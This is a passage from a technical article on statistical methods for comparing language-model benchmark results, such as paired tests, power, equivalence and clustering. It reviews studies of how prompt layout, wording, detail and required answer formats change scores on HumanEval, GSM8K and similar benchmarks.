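|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 430 | 4.8 points | 2.8 points | 1.7 points |
| 10% | 860 | 6.8 points | 3.9 points | 2.4 points |
| 20% | 1,740 | 9.6 points | 5.6 points | 3.4 points |

These figures use the bell-curve approximation, which is rough when there are few flips. *Qistas* (2026), a protocol for testing models for bias, reports a similar result from an exact calculation. With 20 flips, the test has 80% power only if the true split is at least 80 to 20. On HumanEval, that split would be about 16 problems gained and 4 lost, a gap of 7.3 points.

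The share of answers that flip between formats matters as much as the number of questions. *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (2026) found that a 3.0-point gain from one change to a video question-answering system was more informative than a 3.5-point gain from another, because the first change flipped far fewer answers.

A test can detect gaps smaller than those in the table, but it usually won't. If a new format is truly 3 points better and 10% of questions flip, a single HumanEval run of each format has less than a one-in-four chance of reaching significance. A significant result would overstate the benefit, because the exact test requires a lead of at least six problems, or 3.7 points. Published gains from small benchmarks probably include many of these overestimates.

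Benchmarks with more questions can also miss small gaps. Of the 40 comparisons in Kotawala's study, all seven with gaps of 2 points or less had less than 80% power, as did four of the ten with gaps between 2 and 5 points. All the comparisons with larger gaps reached 80%.

### What repeated answers add

Running every question several times with each format reduces the number of chance flips. Miller splits the variance of a paired difference into the data noise that remains after pairing, ω², and the prediction noise of each side. With K answers per question on both sides, the standard error is

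SE = √((ω² + σ_A²/K + σ_B²/K) / N)

where σ_A² and σ_B² are the prediction variances for a single answer. In Miller's example, 198 questions are spread evenly from impossible to certain, and the two models' chances of solving them have a correlation of 0.5. With one answer per question, the smallest difference detectable with 80% power is 13.2 points. With ten answers it is 7.5.

Most of what remains is ω², which measures how much the two models differ in which questions they tend to get wrong. It should be much smaller for two prompts on one model. If the prompts had no effect, the model would have the same chance of solving each question with both, and ω² would be zero. If the correlation in Miller's example were 0.9 instead of 0.5, ten answers per question would be enough to detect a difference of about 4.5 points. Repeats are therefore more useful for comparing prompts than for comparing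 models, provided the prompts do not change which questions the model tends to get wrong.

Even a meaningless change to the prompt can raise accuracy on some questions and lower it on others. In *The Illusion of Robustness*, Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026) placed about 10,000 tokens of made-up words before benchmark questions and asked each question 20 times with and without them. GPT-5.5's average on GPQA rose by only 0.6 points, but its accuracy on individual questions moved up or down by an average of 4.9 points, after subtracting the change expected from sampling. On the tenth of questions with the largest drops, accuracy fell by an average of 12.2 points. Gains on other questions offset these losses, so a different set of questions could have produced a different average. The added text is much longer than a new delimiter, but the experiment shows why ω² is unlikely to be exactly zero.

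McNemar's test requires each question to be marked right or wrong, so it does not work on results averaged over several runs, where a question may be solved seven times out of ten. The usual method is to subtract one format's average from the other's for each question and divide the standard deviation of those N differences by √N, which gives the standard error of the mean difference. Kotawala suggests bootstrapping the differences instead.

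With enough repeats, even a trivial difference becomes statistically significant, so whether a gap is large enough to matter is a separate decision. Wang imagines two models answering 100 true-or-false questions, one with a 60% chance of getting each question right and the other with a 61% chance. Enough repeats would establish the difference, but either model could score 100% by answering each question many times and taking the majority answer.

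### Showing that two formats are equally good

A p-value of 0.30 means that the flips would not be surprising if the two formats performed equally well. They would also be unsurprising if the new format were several points better, since the 95% interval for 10 gains and 5 losses extends to 7.7 points, so the p-value does not show that the formats are equal. Even identical scores would be weak evidence of that. If the new format gained eight problems and lost eight, the gap would be zero, but its interval would extend 4.8 points in each direction.

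An interval is more useful here than a p-value because it shows the range of differences reasonably compatible with the results. To claim equivalence, researchers choose a margin, the largest difference they consider unimportant, and check whether the whole interval lies inside it. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) advises setting the margin before seeing the data and basing it on something concrete, such as a known level of noise. Sometimes it is enough to show that a format is not worse by more than the margin, for example when other software needs the answers as JSON. In that case, only the lower end of the interval matters.

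The standard equivalence procedure is two one-sided tests, one against each end of the margin. At the usual 5% level, this means checking whether the 90% interval fits inside the margin. Singh applied this reasoning to two compressed versions of the model Qwen2.5-7B, whose scores on 1,000 GSM8K questions differed by 0.58 points. Between the two versions, 9.1% of answers changed from right to wrong and 8.5% from wrong to right. Singh calculated that showing equivalence within 2 points would take 2,730 questions.

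Even that number is probably too low. Singh's formula gives an 80% chance of passing each one-sided test, but if the versions are truly equal, the chance of passing both is only 60%. An 80% chance of passing both requires

N = (1.645 + 1.282)² × f / m²

where m is the margin. With 17.66% of answers flipping and a margin of 2 points, this comes to about 3,780 questions. If 10% of answers flip, it is about 2,140. HumanEval's 164 problems could establish equivalence only within about 7 points, which is too wide to be of much use in choosing a prompt.

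A difference can also be statistically significant and still fall within the equivalence margin. *NOLLI* (2026) gave models the same logic puzzles in English and Korean, with 900 pairs per model. McNemar's test showed a significant difference for four models, none larger than 4.8 points. All twelve models that could do the puzzles at all also passed an equivalence test with a 10-point margin. Both results are correct, but nearly every format effect would count as unimportant under a margin that wide.

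The choice of interval needs care on benchmarks with fewer than about 100 questions. Bowyer and colleagues simulated paired results and found that the usual intervals contained the true difference too rarely. They recommend a Bayesian interval that accounts for the pairing. A simpler Bayesian method that ignores the pairing is also reasonable, but gives wider intervals.

### Questions that come in groups

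All these calculations treat the questions as independent, but versions of the same problem are not. If a new format helps with one version, it will often help with the others, so gains on six versions of one problem are weaker evidence than gains on six unrelated problems.

Miller's clustered standard error allows for this. With dᵢ as the difference between the formats on question i and d̄ as the average difference, it is

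SE = (1/N) × √(sum over groups of (sum of dᵢ − d̄ within the group)²)

The clustered standard error adds up the deviations within each group before squaring them, so deviations in the same direction count for more. Suppose a benchmark has ten versions of each of ten problems, and a new format gains six correct answers and loses none. The exact p-value is 0.031 and the ordinary standard error is 2.4 points. If all six gains are on versions of the same problem, the clustered standard error is 5.7 points, and the 6-point gap is well within the range of chance.

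Grouping can change conclusions on large benchmarks as well. Kotawala compared neighbouring models on a leaderboard for MMLU-Pro, a test of 12,032 questions in 14 subjects. Four of the nine gaps were too small for the benchmark to detect reliably if the questions were treated as independent, and six were too small once the calculation allowed for grouping by subject. Detecting one gap of 6.6 points seemed to require only 432 questions, but the gap came mostly from a few subjects, and allowing for grouping raised the requirement to 13,621.

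Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, tested how much the number of templates matters on GSM-Symbolic, which uses templates to produce many versions of GSM8K problems. A small mathematics model answered sets of 100 problems. The standard deviation of its score was 2.7 points when each problem came from a different template and 9.2 points when the set had ten problems from each of ten templates. In the second case, ordinary 95% intervals contained the target score only 51% of the time because they treated the 100 problems as independent.

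Survey statisticians have a formula for this effect. If each source supplies V questions and the correlation between results from the same source is ρ, the standard error grows by a factor of about

√(1 + (V − 1)ρ)

In Qiu's data ρ was 0.74, so using ten versions of each template multiplies the standard error by about 2.8. The increase from 2.7 to 9.2 points was larger than that, partly because the set of 100 templates included much of the available pool and so varied less than a sample from an unlimited pool would. With 20 templates, going from five to ten versions of each would reduce the standard deviation by only about 2%.

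The correlation depends on the source. It was only about 0.04 for programming tasks from the same code repository in SWE-bench Verified, which tests fixing real software bugs. Resampling whole groups does not fully solve the problem either when the correlation is high and there are few sources. On the ten-template sets, intervals calculated this way contained the target score 85% of the time. Qiu recommends estimating the correlation from earlier systems' results on the same benchmark or, if there are none, from a pilot run with several problems from each of at least 15 sources.

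Qiu's figures are for single scores. In a paired comparison of formats, the difficulty of a template that is hard with both formats largely cancels out, so the correlation that matters is the one between the differences, which can be far smaller. Its median was 0.001 in Kotawala's MMLU-Pro comparisons. But it rose to 0.036 for the 6.6-point gap, and with hundreds of questions per subject, that multiplied the number of questions required by more than 30. A format that helps with only one kind of problem would have the same effect, so a test set for comparing formats should include as many different problems as possible before adding versions of any of them.

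## Changing the layout, wording or detail of the task

In July 2025, Thureck and colleagues at Humboldt University of Berlin gave GPT-4o five versions of each of the 164 HumanEval problems. They ran each version ten times at the model's default settings, which produced 8,200 replies.

For the JSON, Markdown and YAML versions, they sorted each original prompt into fields such as signature, description, note and examples, and left the wording unchanged, including spelling mistakes. For the fifth version, they asked a small model, Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2, to rewrite the docstrings to be clearer and more helpful.

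| Version | Average pass rate | Problems solved in all ten runs | Problems solved in none |
|---|---|---|---|
| JSON | 90.1% | 79.9% | 4.9% |
| Markdown | 89.0% | 78.7% | 4.9% |
| Original | 88.6% | 75.0% | 3.7% |
| YAML | 87.3% | 73.2% | 5.5% |
| Rewritten docstrings | 74.8% | 63.4% | 18.3% |

The four layouts scored within 2.8 points of each other, while rewriting the docstrings lowered the score by 13.8 points. The last column shows that the number of problems GPT-4o never solved rose from 6 to 30 with the rewritten docstrings. Those 24 problems are 14.6% of the benchmark, so they could account for about the whole drop. Clumsy wording would more likely reduce ten passes to six or seven than to zero, so many of the rewritten docstrings probably described a slightly different function.

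Thureck and colleagues suggest instead that the Mistral model fitted the wording to its own training data, which made it less suitable for GPT-4o. They also acknowledge that the rewritten text may contain mistakes, as they checked only a sample of it.

GPT-4o's ten replies to the same problem were also more alike with JSON and YAML than with the original layout. But YAML had the lowest pass rate of the four layouts, so the more uniform code was not more often correct.

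### What the unpaired tests could not detect

Thureck and colleagues compared all five versions with a Kruskal–Wallis test, then pairs of versions with Mann–Whitney tests. Both tests treat the results as if each version had its own set of 164 problems. They still showed that the rewritten docstrings did worse than JSON (p = 0.002). JSON and Markdown showed no significant gain over the original.

The published shares imply that GPT-4o's pass rate varied from problem to problem with a standard deviation of about 25 points. The standard error of one version's average is then 25/√164, or about 2 points, and the standard error of the difference between two versions is 2.8 points if their results aren't paired by problem. A new layout would have to score about 5.5 points higher, or two standard errors, to stand out from noise. That is nearly twice the gap between the best and worst layouts here.

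A paired comparison would have been more sensitive, although its standard error depends on how strongly pass rates for the same problem correlate between layouts. If the correlation were 0.8, the standard error of a difference would be about 1.3 points, and the 2.8-point gap between JSON and YAML would have a 95% interval of roughly 0.3 to 5.3 points. That suggests a real difference, but the evidence is not strong after correcting for the ten possible pairs of versions. JSON's 1.5-point lead over the original could still easily be due to chance.

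The order of the runs adds some doubt. Thureck and colleagues finished one version before starting the next, so any change in OpenAI's service during the evening would look like an effect of layout. Mixing the versions at random would have avoided this.

### The 76-point difference on LLaMA-2

Papers on prompt format still cite a much larger effect. *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design* (Sclar, Choi and colleagues, 2023) found a 76-point difference between equivalent formats on LLaMA-2-13B, an open model from Meta.

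The formats come from a small grammar. A format such as "Passage: … || Answer: …" consists of field names, a separator after each name, and spacing between the fields. The grammar varies the separators and spacing, puts the field names in capitals or lower case, and numbers the options as (A), [A] or in Roman numerals. The words stay the same, and extra rules exclude combinations that look unnatural.

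Sclar and colleagues tested the formats on 53 tasks, of which 19 were multiple-choice and 34 were text classification. Each prompt included one or five worked examples in the format under test. For the main results, a question counted as correct if the model gave the right option the highest probability among the valid ones, so the model did not have to write out an answer.

The 76-point difference is an extreme case. With ten random formats per task, the median difference between the best and worst format was 7.5 points. In every LLaMA-2 setting, the difference was at least 15 points on a fifth of the tasks. For GPT-3.5, with a pool of 320 formats, the median difference was 6.4 points and the maximum was 56. These figures compare the best format with the worst, so two formats picked at random would usually be closer together.

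The format could also change which model scored higher. When one of LLaMA-2-13B and LLaMA-2-70B led by at least 2 points with one format, the other led by at least 2 points with a second format in 14% of cases. In about three quarters of these reversals, both leads were statistically significant on 1,000 questions.

These results are poor guides to HumanEval or GSM8K scores today. The tasks involved no code or written-out reasoning, the worked examples repeated the format several times in each prompt, and most of the models had not been trained to follow instructions.

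Later studies found that the scoring method accounts for much of the sensitivity. *Flaw or Artifact?* (Hua, Tang and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models with 12 prompt templates per benchmark, using greedy decoding. On ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions, Gemma-2-9B's accuracy had a standard deviation of 28 points across the templates when it was scored by the probabilities it gave to the options. When it wrote out its answers and another language model marked them, the standard deviation fell to 0.5 points. On the MATH benchmark, results were about as stable when a program that recognises equivalent mathematical expressions marked the answers as when a language model did.

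Average scores were stable, but the results on some individual questions changed between templates. Human annotators checked GPT-4.1-mini's answers to 50 MATH questions under all 12 templates. For 34 of the questions (68%), the model was either right under every template or wrong under every template. For the other 16, the result varied across templates.

Layout can still have a large effect, even on a model that scores about the same with most layouts. *A Single Character can Make or Break Your LLM Evals* (2025) compares 30 separator characters. Llama-3.1-8B scored between 35.0% and 74.9% on ARC-Challenge, depending on the character. On CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, the larger Llama-3.1-70B scored between 79.0% and 81.4% with 29 of the characters, but only 65.0% with a question mark.

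### Typos, padding and paraphrases

Most of these experiments used small or old models. In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), most of them at Meta, also tested Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5, two leading models of 2025 that have since been superseded. The latest version of their paper, from October 2026, covers four groups of changes:

- Word-level changes include typos, missing short words such as "of", extra spaces, and words split in two or run together.
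- Padding places five quotation marks, spaces or line breaks before and after the prompt.
- Added text can be a persona, an emotional appeal or an explanatory paraphrase.
- Paraphrases by GPT-4o replace the original question with new vocabulary, new sentence structure or both.

The main results come from six multiple-choice benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning, without worked examples. The figures below are for the most damaging change in each group, in points lost from the unchanged prompt:

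| Model | Word-level changes | Padding | Added text | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| Qwen3 32B | 7.5 | 5.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.5 | 6.7 | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 |

Word-level changes lowered every model's score, but the changes were heavy. In the typo test, each word had a 50% chance of being selected for misspelling. Lighter changes did less harm. Extra spaces around punctuation lowered Claude Opus 4.5's score by only 0.2 points, while padding with spaces or line breaks raised it by 1.5 and 1.0 points, respectively.

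Paraphrasing had little effect on most models, but it raised Llama 3.1 8B's score by 1.8 to 3.2 points. Romanou and colleagues suggest that the models may be robust to paraphrase, or that GPT-4o's standardised wording may have made the questions easier. The results probably differ from those of the Humboldt experiment because the rewriting was better. GPT-4o is a much stronger writer than a 7-billion-parameter model, and three annotators gave its paraphrases 4 or 5 out of 5 in about 98% of their ratings.

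GPT-5 is the exception, with a loss of 5.7 points. The 95% interval runs from 0.7 to 12.4 points, depending on which benchmarks the average includes. Apart from padding, almost every other change, including extra spaces around punctuation, also lowered GPT-5's score by 3.6 to 5.7 points. Because these changes are so different, the similar losses may have a common cause, such as an unusually high score in the run with the unchanged prompt. A second run of that prompt would have helped to check this, but Romanou and colleagues ran each version only once.

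### When the model copies the typos into its code

An appendix to *Brittlebench* has results for HumanEval and GSM8K, again without worked examples:

| Prompt | HumanEval, Qwen3 32B | HumanEval, Llama 3.3 70B | GSM8K, Qwen3 32B | GSM8K, Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 37.2% | 47.6% | 65.1% | 53.8% |
| Word-level changes | 0.9% | 1.8% | 50.2% | 50.5% |
| Padding | 30.7% | 36.8% | 20.5% | 49.2% |
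| Added text | 17.8% | 40.2% | 53.7% | 65.6% |

Word-level changes reduced both HumanEval scores almost to zero, mainly because the models copied the errors into their code. One reply contained the line `return numbe r - i nt(numbe r)`. The formula correctly removes the whole-number part of a decimal, as the problem asks, but Python does not allow a space inside a name, so the program cannot run.

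A HumanEval prompt is partly English and partly code. A reader can ignore a typo in the English, but the names of the function and its inputs have to be exact. If a typo changes the function's name and the model copies it, even a working function fails, because the tests call the original name. Copying a misspelt "gallons" from a GSM8K problem does no such harm, because the scoring program checks the number. The losses of 36 and 46 points on HumanEval are therefore weak evidence of whether the models understood the damaged descriptions. A fairer test would damage only the English.

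The scores with the unchanged prompt are also suspiciously low. *Brittlebench* reports 47.6% for Llama 3.3 70B, while *More Than a Score* (Zi, Menon and Guha, 2025) reports 74.4% on the same 164 problems. The gap of 26.8 points, or 44 problems, is more than twice the loss from padding. *Brittlebench* used the standard HumanEval set-up of a common evaluation program, whereas *More Than a Score* explicitly told the model to complete the function and put its solution in a code block. Differences in the instruction and in how answers were extracted probably account for much of the gap.

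A poor starting point may also explain why added text raised Llama 3.3 70B's GSM8K score by 11.8 points. The same kind of text lowered Qwen3 32B's score by 11.3 points, and padding lowered it by 44.6. Romanou and colleagues attribute the padding result to unstable reasoning because they saw no obvious damage to the replies. Without separate figures for parseability (the share of replies from which the program gets a valid answer), it is hard to know how much of the loss came from the reasoning.

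### How much of the variance comes from the prompt

Romanou and colleagues also estimate how much of the variation in a model's results comes from the prompt. Like Miller, they split the variance into a part between questions and a part within each question, but they compare different versions of the prompt instead of repeated runs. They attribute the within-question share of the total variance to the prompt. This share was about half for most of the open models and more than a quarter for Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.

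The prompt can account for a large share of the variance even when the score changes little. Suppose a benchmark has two questions, and a model answers the first correctly only with prompt A and the second only with prompt B. Its score is 50% with either prompt, but the prompt's share of the variance is 100%.

The share also includes prediction noise. Because each version ran only once, a question that flips by chance looks the same as one that flips because of the prompt. Romanou and colleagues acknowledge this and call their estimate an upper bound. They assume the noise is small because decoding was approximately deterministic. That assumption is reasonable for Claude Opus 4.5, which ran at temperature 0, but weaker for GPT-5.

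Noise alone could produce a large share of the variation in scores across prompts. The curve Wang fitted to many models implies that prediction noise makes up half the variance even when the prompt stays the same. Running the unchanged prompt several times would give an estimate of the noise to subtract.

The same problem affects the finding that a single change altered the ranking of the six open models in 63% of cases. Models with similar scores can also swap places when nothing changes, and the paper does not report how often this would have happened.

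### Adding detail

Zi and colleagues varied how much detail the prompt gave about the task. They had GPT-4.1 write a detailed, step-by-step description of each function from the problem and its reference solution. They then made shorter versions by summarising this description, keeping only some of its paragraphs, or deleting blocks of sentences. The least detailed prompt contained the function's signature and no description.

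They applied this to HumanEval and to 120 harder C++ problems from ParEval, a benchmark of scientific computing. Half of these use OpenMP, a system for splitting work among processor cores. The table gives the results for Qwen2.5-Coder-14B on HumanEval and on the 60 OpenMP problems, with one greedy answer per problem:

| Description | HumanEval | ParEval, OpenMP |
|---|---|---|
| None, signature only | 28.0% | 48.3% |
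| Summary of up to 200 words | 92.1% | 80.0% |
| Full detail | 86.0% | 96.7% |
| Original benchmark prompt | 86.6% | 66.7% |

These effects are far larger than the 2.8-point range among layouts in the Humboldt experiment. On HumanEval, short summaries produced most of the gain. The model scored 79.9% with a 50-word summary and 86.0% with a 100-word summary. The full description did no better than the original docstring, so the docstrings seem to contain most of the useful information for this model.

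The model still solved 46 of the 164 HumanEval problems from the signature alone. Some function names, such as `has_close_elements`, reveal much of what the function should do. The model may also have seen the problems during training, because HumanEval has been public since 2021.

On the OpenMP problems, full detail raised the score by 30 points over the original prompt. But GPT-4.1 was given the solutions and wrote these descriptions as implementation hints, so the tested model had less of the problem left to solve. Zi and colleagues also checked the detailed descriptions with Qwen2.5-Coder-14B and edited or regenerated 19 of the 60 OpenMP ones to reach their target, so the 96.7% score partly reflects how they chose the prompts.

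The drop on HumanEval from 92.1% with 200 words to 86.0% with full detail is a difference of ten problems. Zi and colleagues suggest that very long prompts may distract the model. The strength of the evidence for a drop depends on how many problems changed from pass to fail and how many changed from fail to pass. Ten losses and no gains would give an exact p of 0.002 in McNemar's test, while 20 losses and 10 gains would give 0.10.

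### Removing detail

*When Prompt Under-Specification Improves Code Correctness* (Akli, Cordy and colleagues, 2026) removed detail from HumanEval and from 1,055 problems in LiveCodeBench, a collection of competitive programming tasks. GPT-5-mini wrote up to three altered versions of each prompt, one missing a single condition, one with vaguer wording, and one with typos and formatting errors. Ten models, including Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5-mini itself, answered each version once at a reported temperature of 0.

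In one HumanEval problem, the original task is to insert a number between every two consecutive elements of a list. One version omits the condition about where to insert the number, although an example still shows it. The vaguer version keeps that condition but changes the function name from `intersperse` to `place_between`.

Typos and formatting errors lowered the average HumanEval score by only about 1 point, and Claude Sonnet 4's score did not change at all. The near-total failures in *Brittlebench* therefore came from much heavier damage. The other two changes had larger effects, which the flip counts describe in more detail. The counts below are averages over the ten models:

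| Benchmark and change | Fail to pass | Pass to fail | Change in score |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval, condition removed | 4.7 | 24.0 | −11.8 points |
| HumanEval, vaguer wording | 7.9 | 19.5 | −7.1 points |
| LiveCodeBench, condition removed | 29.4 | 38.7 | −0.9 points |
| LiveCodeBench, vaguer wording | 41.1 | 43.0 | −0.2 points |

The losses on HumanEval are too one-sided to be chance, even for individual models. With vaguer wording, Claude Sonnet 4 solved one problem it had failed with the original wording and failed 12 it had solved (p = 0.003). On LiveCodeBench it gained 52 problems and lost 64, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.31).

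Akli and colleagues attribute the difference to the structure of the prompts. A HumanEval docstring averages 231 characters and often mentions each condition only once. A LiveCodeBench problem has a full description, a list of constraints, an input and output specification, and several worked samples. If a detail is missing from one of these, the model can often recover it from another.

The vaguer prompts changed both the docstrings and the names, so Akli and colleagues separated the effects by running HumanEval again with the vaguer docstrings and the original function names. The vaguer docstrings alone lowered scores by an average of 3.9 points, and renaming the functions and their inputs lowered them by another 3.2. A function name can itself be a short description of the task. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 96.3% with the vaguer docstrings, slightly more than with the original prompts, but 89.0%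 once the names changed too.

### Do vaguer prompts sometimes help?

Akli and colleagues also argue that some of the gains on LiveCodeBench are real improvements. They think a word or number in the original prompt can lead a model to a memorised but wrong method, and that removing it makes the model work from the problem itself.

In Akli and colleagues' main example, the task is to find the shortest journey that visits every city in a road network. The correct answer is twice the total length of the roads minus the longest path through the network. With the original prompt, the model subtracted the longest single road and got 14 instead of 11. After they removed the upper limit on road length, the model used the correct formula. They suggest that the limit, together with a warning about large numbers, had led the model to the wrong method.

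The change to the prompt may have produced the correct formula, but a single run cannot establish that, because another change, or a second run of the same prompt, might have produced it too. Even tiny changes can turn a wrong answer into a right one. *Do Language Models Know Which Words Steer Their Reasoning?* (2026) reports the effect of suppressing one inert word of the prompt inside the small model Qwen-3.5-4B as it answered GSM8K questions. On the questions where the method found such a word, the final answer changed 23.0% of the time, and 13.5% of the answers changed from wrong to right.

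As further evidence, Akli and colleagues point to problems on which several models improved. With vaguer wording, at least two models changed from fail to pass on 69 LiveCodeBench problems. But the ten models made 411 such changes in total. If these were spread at random across the 1,055 problems, about 60 problems would have at least two. For prompts with conditions removed, the same calculation gives about 30 problems, and the actual number was 27. The overlap is close to what chance would produce, so it does not show that the original prompts were misleading.

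Akli and colleagues also highlight the 33 problems on which at least two models improved with vaguer wording and none got worse. Choosing problems this way guarantees that gains outnumber losses, so these results don't strengthen the case that vaguer wording can help. A better test would be to rerun the original and altered prompts for these problems several times each and check whether the gains remain.

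### Separating layout from information

An edit changes only the layout if a program could reverse it and recover the original text. Converting a HumanEval prompt to JSON passes this test, apart from details such as the original headings and spacing, and so does changing separators or numbering styles, as in Sclar and colleagues' study. Removing a condition fails it because nothing in the new text shows what is missing.

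Paraphrases are harder to classify because no program can reverse them. A paraphrase leaves a coding task unchanged if the same programs count as correct under both descriptions. Changing "at least 3" to "more than 3" barely alters the wording but describes a different function. Romanou and colleagues checked whether each altered question still had the same answer and found only 5 failures among 2,400 of the riskier word-level changes. That check suits multiple-choice questions, but a function needs a stricter one because it has to give the right result for every input in the tests.

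Repeated runs can show which rewordings to check. If a model solves a problem in nearly every run with the old wording and never with the new, someone should compare the two descriptions before attributing the failures to style. In the Humboldt experiment, this would have meant reading about 30 docstrings.

The size of a score difference does not show what kind of change caused it. In *Reasoning, Code, or Both?*, Kutakh (2026) tested Claude Haiku 4.5 on 1,000 GSM-Symbolic problems, then changed the names and numbers, making each a new problem with the same structure. Although the content had changed, accuracy with written-out reasoning fell by only 1.3 points, which is less than the range among layouts of the same HumanEval problems. Some studies also mix different kinds of change. *Beyond Prompt Engineering* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2026) combines paraphrases with added context and deliberate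 ambiguity, and uses a language model's ratings instead of tests, so its results do not show how wording affects accuracy.

Rewriting can also make existing information easier to use. *From Failing to Passing* (Akli, Akli and colleagues, 2026) gives rules for restating or reordering a task without adding facts. One rule turns "1 ≤ n ≤ 10⁵" into "n is at least 1 and at most 100000". When a model failed a problem, the researchers applied the rules and let the model try again. Models then solved up to 21.6% of the problems they had failed on LiveCodeBench, and up to 13.8% on APPS, another set of programming problems.

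These figures do not show that the rules would raise a model's overall score, because they could not include losses on problems that the model had already solved. In the earlier experiment with vaguer wording, Claude Sonnet 4 passed 52 LiveCodeBench problems that it had failed with the original prompts, or about 10% of its failures, but it also failed 64 that it had previously solved. Counting only the 52 would make vaguer wording look like an improvement.

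## The required answer format and the program that reads the answer

Requiring an answer in a fixed form, such as JSON, can lower a benchmark score in two ways. The model may solve fewer problems, or it may solve them but write replies that the extraction program cannot read. Both count as wrong answers, so the score alone does not separate the two causes. A better extraction program fixes only the second.

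### Correct answers that score as wrong

In one GSM8K problem, Eliza earns $10 an hour for the first 40 hours of the week and 1.2 times as much for overtime. She works 45 hours, so she earns $400 plus 5 × $12, or $460. *Let Me Speak Freely?* (Tam, Wu and colleagues, 2024) reports that GPT-3.5 Turbo solved this problem in ordinary text but got it wrong when required to use a structured format, an error that no extraction program can correct.

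A correct reply that ends "The final answer is $460" may get no credit. One strict rule that Tam and colleagues tested accepts only digits directly after "The final answer is", so the dollar sign makes the match fail. They compared this rule with a more lenient method, in which Claude 3 Haiku extracts the answer from each reply. GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 43.7% under the strict rule and 75.5% under the lenient method, while Llama 3 8B scored 46.9% and 55.7%. Llama therefore leads by about 3 points under the strict rule but trails by about 20 under the lenient method.

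Code inside JSON is more fragile. A JSON string cannot contain an actual line break, so the model has to write the whole function on one line, with `\n` wherever a new line begins and a backslash before each double quotation mark. Even if the function is correct, a standard JSON parser rejects the reply if the model breaks the lines normally or puts the object in a Markdown code block, whose fence marks are not JSON.

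Other mistakes leave the JSON valid but break the code. Suppose a function ends with `return "\n".join(lines)`, which puts a line break between pieces of text. Inside JSON this must be written as `return \"\\n\".join(lines)`, with two backslashes before the n. If the model writes only one, the JSON reader converts `\n` into an actual line break inside a Python string, which Python does not allow, so the program cannot run. The reply counts as parseable and the failure looks like a coding error, although the model made only an escaping mistake.

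A faulty version of `has_close_elements` that compares only neighbouring numbers would be a genuine loss, since the JSON reader and Python both accept it. Free-form code can also be hard to extract, which may be one reason o3-mini scored low without a required format in the study by Jadhav and colleagues.

### The Format Sensitivity Index study

*Format Sensitivity Index* (Mehta, 2026) measured how accuracy and parseability vary with the wrapper, the fixed text that tells the model how to answer. Four models from 2024 answered 200 questions from each of seven benchmarks (GSM8K and six sets of yes-or-no or multiple-choice questions). Each model answered every question under five wrappers, with five random seeds per wrapper, for a total of 140,000 replies.

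The plain wrapper required the answer alone. The JSON wrapper required an object with a single "answer" field and did not allow Markdown. Two others required labelled lines, in one case between begin and end markers, and the last required reasoning followed by an answer line.

The Format Sensitivity Index is a model's accuracy with its best wrapper minus its accuracy with its worst. Mehta calculated it for each benchmark and averaged the seven results, then did the same for parseability:

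| Model | Accuracy range | 95% interval | Parseability range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | 76.3 points | 60.7–87.2 | 96.9 points |
| Gemma-2-9B | 55.4 points | 41.8–65.5 | 74.3 points |
| Mistral-7B | 22.1 points | 8.8–37.9 | 28.4 points |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 2.4 points | 1.4–3.5 | 0.3 points |

Chance alone makes any range larger than zero, but it could not produce ranges of 55 or 76 points here.

With the JSON wrapper, 85.3% of Phi-4's replies opened with a code fence, despite the ban on Markdown. The parser could read only 2.8% of the replies, and accuracy was 0.7%. Random guessing would score between 20% and 50% on the six benchmarks with fixed options, so the low accuracy reflects unread replies rather than a lack of knowledge. Removing the fence marks before parsing would probably have recovered most of the answers.

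Mehta also fitted a regression to the 140 combinations of model, benchmark and wrapper:

accuracy = β × parseability + model effect + benchmark effect + wrapper effect + error

The estimated coefficient on parseability, β, was 0.819 ± 0.034. Accuracy was about 8 points lower when parseability was 10 points lower, controlling for model, benchmark and wrapper. Parseability explained 82% of the variance that the other terms left unexplained.

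Part of this link comes from the scoring, which counts every unreadable reply as wrong. If a model answers 80% of questions correctly with any wrapper but the program can read only half of its replies, its accuracy is 40%. Plotting such a model's accuracy against the share of readable replies would give a slope of 0.8. The regression shows that unreadable replies caused much of the variation in this study, but it doesn't show whether the wrappers also changed the quality of the answers.

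Prompt length is unlikely to explain the differences. Mehta padded the prompts with whitespace to make their lengths similar, and the average accuracy range was 39.1 points overall and 39.4 points where lengths differed by at most 5%. But the padding itself may have affected accuracy, since Romanou and colleagues found that adding a few characters could substantially change some models' scores.

### Replies that run out of room

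Mehta limited every reply to 24 tokens, or roughly 18 English words. That is enough for a letter or a number, but not for most written solutions. On Eliza's problem, a model might get only as far as "she worked 45 − 40 = 5 hours of overtime". Mehta's program takes the last number in a reply as the GSM8K answer, so this reply would be parseable but give the wrong answer, 5.

A reply can therefore hit the length limit and still be parseable. Mehta recorded reply lengths but does not report how many replies hit the limit. The reasoning wrapper still did best for some combinations of model and benchmark, so the limit did not ruin its results everywhere. But the GSM8K results are a poor guide to how these wrappers compare when replies have enough room.

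Fan (2026), in *Capacity, Not Format*, tested the effect of a limit directly. Claude Haiku 4.5 answered 100 problems from the hardest level of the MATH benchmark, with ordinary step-by-step reasoning or with a long JSON form that had fields for the known values, the approach and each step. The scores are averages over three runs:

| Format | Token limit | Accuracy | Replies that hit the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
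| Step by step | 2,048 | 88.7% | 0% |
| JSON | 2,048 | 52.5% | 49% |
| JSON | 4,096 | 81.7% | 9% |
| JSON | 8,192 | 84.0% | 2% |

Requiring JSON seemed to lower scores by 36 points at the lowest output limit, but lowered them by less than 5 when the limit was four times as high. Fan still reports no parsing failures, because the extraction program uses the last number in the text when it cannot read the JSON, and an unfinished solution nearly always contains a number.

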